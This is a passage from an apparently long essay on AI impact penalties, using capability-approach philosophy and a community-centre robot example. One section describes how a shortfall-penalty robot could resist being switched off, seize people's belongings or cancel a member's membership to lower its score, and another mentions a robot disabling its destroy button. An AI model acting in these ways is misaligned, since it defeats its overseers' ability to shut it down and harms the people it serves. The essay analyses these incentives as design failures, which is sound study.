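OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that it had reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, human agency, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness to intent, which means that a model should serve what people value, within limits set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight, and ordinarily treat their instructions as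 the clearest sign of what they value. Mitelut and colleagues wanted something close to a separate value for agency, but they would probably object to making intent the foundation. If Ana keeps asking for finished letters, her instructions are a reason to write them, and only the separate value gives the model a reason to offer to teach her instead, though how far it should press the offer is a question of paternalism.

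### Help that depends on someone's goodwill

Now suppose the robot leaves its crate on the ramp but moves it whenever Ana asks. She can still go wherever she likes, and her skills are unchanged. Philosophers disagree about whether she is less free.

Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, defends Sen against the philosopher G. A. Cohen's charge that Sen holds an "athletic" ideal, in which only what people actively do for themselves has value. Pettit replies that freedom requires that a person's preference determine what happens, even if someone else does the work. For example, doctors serve an unconscious patient's freedom when they withhold a treatment because she didn't want it. On this view, Ana can be free without lifting the crate herself.

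Pettit sets two conditions for a person to be free. Her preference has to be decisive whatever it is, because otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. It also has to be decisive without depending on anyone's favour, or a subject could become free by flattering the right people. Sen had stated the first condition, and Pettit argues that Sen's reasoning also supports the second.

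Pettit imagines an oil-rich ruler who decides on a whim to provide the poor with food, excellent teachers, subsidised helicopters and treatment in the best foreign hospitals. The poor flourish, and the ruler will probably continue, but nothing obliges him to. Pettit says they have good prospects of functioning well but lack the capability, and that their position is worse still if they must fawn on the ruler's family to keep the benefits.

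Ana's helpful robot meets the first condition, because it clears the ramp or leaves it blocked, as she prefers. It fails the second if the centre's manager or the robot's supplier can end the service at any time and for any reason, because she then depends on their favour, however reliable the robot has been.

Qizilbash, in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, reports the core of Sen's (2001) answer in *Reply*, which concerns three cases of a disabled woman who can't leave her house alone. In the first, nobody helps her. In the second, volunteers acting out of goodwill always help her, and in the third, she has well-paid servants who must obey her. Sen says that she is free to go out in both the second and the third. On Pettit's view, she is unfree in both the first and the second, and Sen thought that a theory of freedom should be able to distinguish between them.

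| | Can Ana go upstairs? | Sen: is she free to? | Pettit: is she free to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crate stays on the ramp | No | No | No |
| The robot moves it on request, but its operator can end the service at will | Yes | Yes | No |
| The robot must move it, and Ana can enforce this | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An impact penalty needs Sen's distinction. If the designer scored the first two rows alike, a robot that ignored Ana would be penalised no more than one that always helped her. The last two rows also differ, but a measure based on probabilities would score them almost the same. If the operator had a 1% chance of ending the service this year, Ana's expected access over the year would fall by at most 1%. Pettit thinks she lacks freedom however likely the favour is to continue, although he accepts that independence comes in degrees, depending on how hard it is for others to impose their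 will.

Qizilbash suggests a way to separate these rows without adopting Pettit's theory. Self-respect is a functioning, and Nussbaum's list includes its social bases. If Ana can't keep her self-respect while asking for favours, then she has fewer capabilities in the second row than in the third. Dependence can also shape what she asks for. Qizilbash discusses Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband lets her do nearly anything she likes. She tells him that she came to share his tastes, or pretended to. If Ana suspected that the staff found her requests a nuisance, she might stop making them, and she would appear satisfied in the robot's record.

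### Planning for the AI's failure

Heitzig and Potham propose, but have not tested, a way to address both kinds of dependence. The designer includes in the robot's world model a probability δ, at every step, that the robot breaks down and does nothing, either for a time or permanently. This gives the robot a reason to avoid arrangements that would fail without it.

They suggest making δ larger than 1 − γ<sub>r</sub>, where γ<sub>r</sub> is the robot's discount factor. A short calculation shows why. If the breakdown is permanent, the share of the robot's discounted future that falls after it is

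$$w = 1 - \frac{1-\gamma_r}{1-\gamma_r(1-\delta)}$$

With γ<sub>r</sub> at 0.99, *w* is only 9% when the failure rate δ is 0.1%, and about half when δ equals 1 − γ<sub>r</sub>, here 1%. In the letter-writing example, the assistant raised Ana's success rate by 5 percentage points when it was on and lowered it by 30 when it was off. If the assistant simply averages her chances of success, the harm outweighs the gain once *w* exceeds one seventh, or about 14%. It would therefore let her skill decline at a failure rate of 0.1%, but protect her skill at 1%, perhaps by teaching her or leaving her the first draft.

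This works only if the robot's model of Ana has her skills fade without practice. If the model treats her ability as fixed, no failure rate will make the robot protect it. The designer also has to choose δ for its effect on the robot's behaviour, since the real breakdown rate of a reliable product would probably be far too low to make the robot protect her skills.

A second version, which deals with betrayal, has the robot assume that it may become permanently corrupted. After the corruption, its formula would count human power with a minus sign, so the robot plans for a future self that tries to make people powerless. This version comes closer to Pettit's concern because it takes into account what would happen to Ana if whoever controlled the ramp turned against her. It should also make the robot less inclined to disable its own destroy button, which people would badly need if it were corrupted.

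Even so, the robot can't supply everything Pettit asks for. It can keep Ana informed, avoid blocking routes that only it can clear, and preserve her ability to manage without it. But only the centre can give her an enforceable claim to a clear ramp, for instance through a rule that staff must move the crate if the robot doesn't, and a complaints procedure that the manager can't overrule.

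## Existing deprivation and conflicts between people's freedoms

Suppose a pallet left on the ramp last year was still blocking it when the robot arrived. If the robot leaves the pallet there, Ana can reach the café and the post room, the same two places she could reach if the robot did nothing. A penalty for reducing her options is therefore zero. If the penalty also counts gains, as AUP's does, the robot would even be penalized for clearing the ramp.

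### The present as the standard

Lindner and colleagues trace this problem to the assumption that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. A building where stairs are the only usable way up suits Ben but not Ana. They also mention a 2019 method by Shah and others that uses the same assumption to learn what people care about. A robot using this method might well infer that nobody minds a pallet that has stood on a ramp for a year.

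Protecting existing options also protects people who have more than their share. Nussbaum points out that landowners' freedom to keep their land obstructs land reform, and that husbands lose a freedom when a state makes marital rape a crime. She concludes that no society can secure even an ample minimum for everyone without limiting freedom in many ways. If an AI running a land registry were penalized for people's losses, it would incur a penalty for every field it transferred from a large estate to a landless family, and the family's gain would not reduce that penalty.

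### What people are owed

In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) compares people's capabilities with the minimum that governments owe every citizen, so it doesn't matter how long someone has been below that minimum or who put her there. People who need more help to reach it should get more. Each nation sets the exact level through its laws and courts. Nussbaum wants it high enough to demand ingenuity but not so high that no country could meet it. *Nussbaum's political liberalism* examines her claim that every nation currently falls short.

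She takes no general position on inequalities above the minimum, but she thinks that for some capabilities, having enough means having an equal amount. Giving women half as many votes as men would insult them, regardless of what they could do with half a vote. For housing, a decent home may be enough even if other people have better ones.

*Beneficent Intelligence* also sets thresholds, but its condition on basic entitlements applies only to people who start above them. London and Heidari add in a footnote that there is at least a duty not to further impede the access of someone already below. The robot would meet this duty by leaving the pallet alone. Their thresholds also depend on a person's characteristics, because a profound disability can put some levels out of reach. Nussbaum keeps the same goal for everyone, with a surrogate who votes or chooses on a person's behalf if necessary.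 Her version is safer for Ana, because a robot that adjusted thresholds to people's bodies might conclude that two places are enough for someone in a wheelchair.

### A penalty for shortfall

A designer could replace the baseline with thresholds. If *e<sub>ik</sub>(s)* is person *i*'s level of capability *k* in state *s*, θ<sub>k</sub> is the threshold and *w<sub>k</sub>* is a weight, the total shortfall is

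$$D(s) = \sum_i \sum_k w_k \max\big(\theta_k - e_{ik}(s),\, 0\big)$$

At every step, the agent receives its task reward minus β times *D*. Suppose the only capability is reaching places in the centre and the threshold is three. The table shows the totals for Ana and Ben.

| What the robot does | Places lost, compared with doing nothing | Places missing below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves last year's pallet on the ramp | 0 | 1 |
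| Clears the pallet away | 0 | 0 |
| Puts its crate on a clear ramp | 2 | 1 |
| Closes the post room to both of them, with the ramp clear | 2 | 0 |

The shortfall penalty gives the robot a reason to clear the pallet, but it doesn't cover losses that leave people above the threshold, such as the closure of the post room. A designer could penalize both shortfalls and these losses.

More seriously, the robot no longer has a reason to stop. Suppose it receives a penalty of *b* per step for each missing place and γ is 0.9, so a permanent shortfall of one place has a total penalty of *b*/(1 − γ), or 10*b*. Carrying its crate to the storeroom takes four steps and earns a reward of 1, and clearing the pallet takes another four steps. If *b* is above 0.1, the robot clears the pallet before moving the crate. If *b* is between 0 and 0.1, it moves the crate first and then clears the pallet without being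 asked.

After that, it would look for the next shortfall. It might resist being switched off while anyone was still below the threshold. It might take things from people who have more than enough, since those losses would not change the sum. It could also have Ana's membership cancelled, if the sum covers only members.

Penalizing the agent only for shortfall that it adds, max(*D(s)* − *D(s′)*, 0) where *s′* is the inaction baseline, removes these incentives, but the agent then again receives no penalty for leaving the pallet. No penalty can avoid every incentive to interfere and still give the agent a reason to relieve existing deprivation. The agent has that reason only if relieving deprivation scores better than doing nothing, which is how Krakovna and colleagues define an incentive to interfere.

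### Leaving help to other instructions

A designer can accept this limit and treat low impact as a duty not to harm. Any duty to help then belongs in the robot's task, so if the centre wants the ramp cleared, it can add that to the task.

An advantage of this division is that people decide when an AI should intervene. Nussbaum makes a similar distinction for states. She thinks good arguments support her list in every country, but she treats it as a basis for persuasion and would allow military or economic sanctions only against grave crimes. A robot has much less authority than a state to impose its idea of what people need.

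Help can also do harm. Wolff and de-Shalit (2007) based *Disadvantage*, a book of political philosophy, partly on interviews with disadvantaged people and those who work with them. Wolff and de-Shalit warn that free school meals and food vouchers can make people feel singled out and patronised, though often because of how officials run the schemes. They also describe Leah, a poor young mother in Israel who left school early to marry. College would give her skills, but if her father forbade it, she might have to leave home and lose the people she depends on. An agent that considered only her lack of education could do her real harm.

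If the robot helps only when instructed to, Ana has to rely on other people, because she doesn't give the robot its tasks. Wolff and de-Shalit argue that even people who did not create a disadvantage at least tolerate it and get used to seeing it. Those who give the instructions may also pass over the people who need help most. Governments and charities may prefer to help people who have just lost their jobs, or homeless people who don't sleep rough, because helping the worst-off costs more and succeeds less often. A robot instructed to help as many members as possible each day would probably make the same choice.

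Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a large penalty as a signal for the designer to give feedback, instead of something the agent has to minimise. This could soften the conflict. The robot could calculate everyone's shortfall, avoid adding to it, and report any existing shortfall to the staff. This seems about right for a robot that moves crates, as long as somebody reads the reports and Ana can complain if nothing happens. It is much less adequate for an AI that runs a welfare system, because such a system is meant to relieve deprivation.

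### Insecurity and losses that spread

Counting places at one moment also misses how long Ana can rely on them. Wolff and de-Shalit define disadvantage as a lack of genuine opportunities for *secure* functionings. A casual worker who could lose her job tomorrow is worse off than a permanent employee on the same wages, even if she never loses it. They also use Sen's example of people in the Sundarban forest of India and Bangladesh who live by gathering wild honey. Tigers kill fifty or more of them a year. Many other people are as poor, but the honey gatherers have to risk their lives to eat. Wolff and de-Shalit don't count risks people take willingly as disadvantages.

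Protecting oneself against a risk can also do harm. In a 1995 Chicago heat wave, more people reportedly died in areas with more crime, apparently because residents were afraid to open their windows or go out. Wolff and de-Shalit, in *On Fertile Functionings*, stress that people also want to be free from the worry of losing what they have. Nussbaum accepts the idea and calls it capability security. She tells the story of Vasanti, an Indian woman who had left an abusive husband and lived on a loan from her brothers, who could call it in or turn her out of the house at any time. A loan from the women's organisation SEWA gave her similar opportunities that she could count on.

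Suppose the robot puts a crate on the ramp on one day in ten, chosen at random. The average number of places Ana can reach falls from 4 to 3.8, a loss of only 5%. But if the residents' committee expects members to attend all twelve meetings in a year, her chance of being able to reach them all is 0.9<sup>12</sup>, or about 28%. Even before she has missed a meeting, she may decide not to stand for the committee. A penalty would reflect this only if it covers some options that take a year.

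Some losses also lead to others. Wolff and de-Shalit call these corrosive disadvantages, and use "fertile functionings" for things that bring further benefits when people have them securely. Their interviewees thought that belonging to a community was probably one of the most fertile. If Ana gives up on the committee, she may lose touch with her neighbours, and then hear about fewer jobs. Wolff and de-Shalit point out that removing the original cause may not undo this kind of harm. The robot can take its crate off the ramp in two steps, but that won't give Ana back her place on the committee. A measure that treats blocking the ramp as fully reversible therefore underestimates the harm.

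An agent could try to predict how losing one capability leads to losing others, but the evidence is often weak. Researchers disagree even about whether a mother's employment helps or slightly harms her child's education. A more modest rule would give extra weight to capabilities that others probably depend on, such as moving around and meeting people. Wolff and de-Shalit also found that disadvantages tend to cluster in the same people. They want governments to break up these clusters until nobody can say who is worst off overall. This would give an AI a reason not to put another burden on someone who already has several.

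### Options to harm other people

Some losses of freedom should not count against the agent. Nussbaum observes that a person is free to do something only if other people are constrained from interfering, so nobody can preserve both Ana's freedom to enter the hall and someone else's freedom to keep her out. Suppose a card club has fitted a bolt inside the hall door to keep others out during its games. If the robot removes the bolt while repairing the door, the club loses the option of keeping them out, and a penalty that covers all options counts this loss as harm.

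A designer could give zero weight to any option whose use would push someone else below a threshold. The bolt would then have no protection if it kept Ana out of meetings she was entitled to attend. The option of taking the last seat in the café would keep its weight, because losing a seat for an hour doesn't put anyone below a reasonable threshold. The weight should be zero rather than negative, because a negative weight would reward the robot for removing anything that members could misuse, such as the kitchen knives.

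### What each person can do and what everyone can do

Some options harm nobody but disappear when too many people use them. In 1983 the philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined ten people in a locked room with a single key. Any of them can pick it up, open the door and leave, but only one person can get out before the door closes for good. Each is free to leave as long as none of the others does, but at least nine will stay inside. Cohen was thinking of workers under capitalism, any one of whom might manage to set up a small business, though they could not all do so.

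Adding up individual options does not reveal this. If the others stay, each person in Cohen's room can either stay or leave, which is 1 bit of empowerment, so the ten have 10 bits in total. The total would be the same if the door stayed open for everyone. With an open door, however, the group could bring about 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, outcomes. In Cohen's room it can bring about only 11 (nobody leaves, or one of the ten does), which is about 3.5 bits. An objective that sums individual empowerment, like the one Yang and colleagues tried for two people, could therefore overstate what people can do together.

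The same mistake could hide damage at the community centre. Suppose the centre has forty members and forty chairs in its hall, but only five people come on a normal evening. If the robot stacks crates on thirty of the chairs, any member who comes can still sit down. No individual's measured options change, but the members can no longer all meet.

The economist Kaushik Basu pointed out in 1987 that a person's capability set depends on what others choose. In Cohen's room, someone who wants to leave is certain to succeed if nobody else tries. If all ten race for the key and are equally fast, her chance is one in ten. So a designer measuring her capability has to assume something about what the others will do.

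Measuring what the group can do together avoids that assumption, but the calculation grows very quickly. Ten members with four places each have more than a million possible combinations. A designer could limit the calculation to options that people need to use at the same time. For example, all forty members should be able to attend an annual meeting, but they don't all need to borrow the same book on the same day. Basu and López-Calva (2011) raise a separate problem in *Functionings and Capabilities*. They doubt that anyone can fully formalise the capability approach, because some important dimensions of life may not fit into any single formal model.

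### When somebody has to lose

Suppose every other space is full, and the robot has to leave a delivery on either the ramp or the stairs for a week. Ben can use either route, so he isn't affected. Carla, Dev and Eve can climb the stairs with a handrail but can't manage the slope of the ramp. They can each reach four places now, while Ana can reach only three because there is a step at the post room door.

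If the robot blocks the ramp, Ana keeps one place and the other three people keep four each. If it blocks the stairs, Ana keeps three places and the others keep two each.

| Rule | Blocking the ramp | Blocking the stairs | What the robot blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss to anyone | Ana loses 2 places | Three people lose 2 each | Neither |
| Largest total | 13 places | 9 places | Ramp |
| Priority to the worst-off | The lowest figure is 1 | The lowest figure is 2 | Stairs |
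| Smallest shortfall below two places | 1 | 0 | Stairs |
| Smallest shortfall below three places | 2 | 3 | Ramp |

The robot has no permissible action here under a ban on any loss. When doing nothing is possible, the ban lets anyone who benefits from the present arrangement, such as the card club with its bolt, veto changes to it.

Maximising the total means minimising the sum of everyone's losses, as a simple impact penalty would. This does not account for Ana having less to begin with, and she bears the whole loss because she is the only person who depends on the ramp.

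Giving strict priority to the worst-off protects her, but it would do so even if three hundred people depended on the stairs. Wolff and de-Shalit call this an extreme view, on which the claims of the worst-off always override everyone else's. A much weaker version favors the worse-off person only when two people would benefit by a similar amount. Heitzig and Potham's formula falls between the two. The robot would narrowly choose to block the ramp with the inequality parameter ξ at 1, and would block the stairs with it at 2.

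The result of a threshold rule depends on where the designer sets the threshold. With a threshold of two places, blocking the stairs leaves nobody short. With a threshold of three, it leaves three people slightly short, and their shortfalls add up to more than Ana's single larger one. With a threshold of four, nobody is above it, so minimising the total shortfall is the same as maximising the total number of places. A higher threshold can therefore give the worst-off person less protection. To prevent this, the designer could use several thresholds and have the robot meet the lowest first, so that everyone had two places before it considered who had three.

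Wolff and de-Shalit argue that as long as some people don't have enough and money is limited, theories of equality, priority and sufficiency lead to much the same policy in practice, which is that governments should find the worst-off and improve their position. This is plausible when a government is deciding whom to help, but the robot is deciding who should lose something, and there the three theories lead to different choices.

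Whichever route the robot blocks, someone may lose access that the centre owes her. Nussbaum reports that Sen thinks nobody can rank the alternatives in such tragic cases. Nussbaum replies that one choice can be clearly better and still wrong somebody. For example, in Aeschylus's *Seven against Thebes*, Eteocles does a terrible thing when he decides to kill his brother, even though the alternative is the destruction of his city.

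Nussbaum also asks how to prevent such a choice from arising again. Many poor parents in India kept their children out of school because the family needed their wages. The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a free midday meal that more than made up for the lost wages, and illiteracy there has almost disappeared. A robot that only compares the penalties for the ramp and the stairs would never look for a solution like this. A robot that also looked for ways to avoid the choice could ask the staff to hold the week's meetings in the café, which all five of them can reach.
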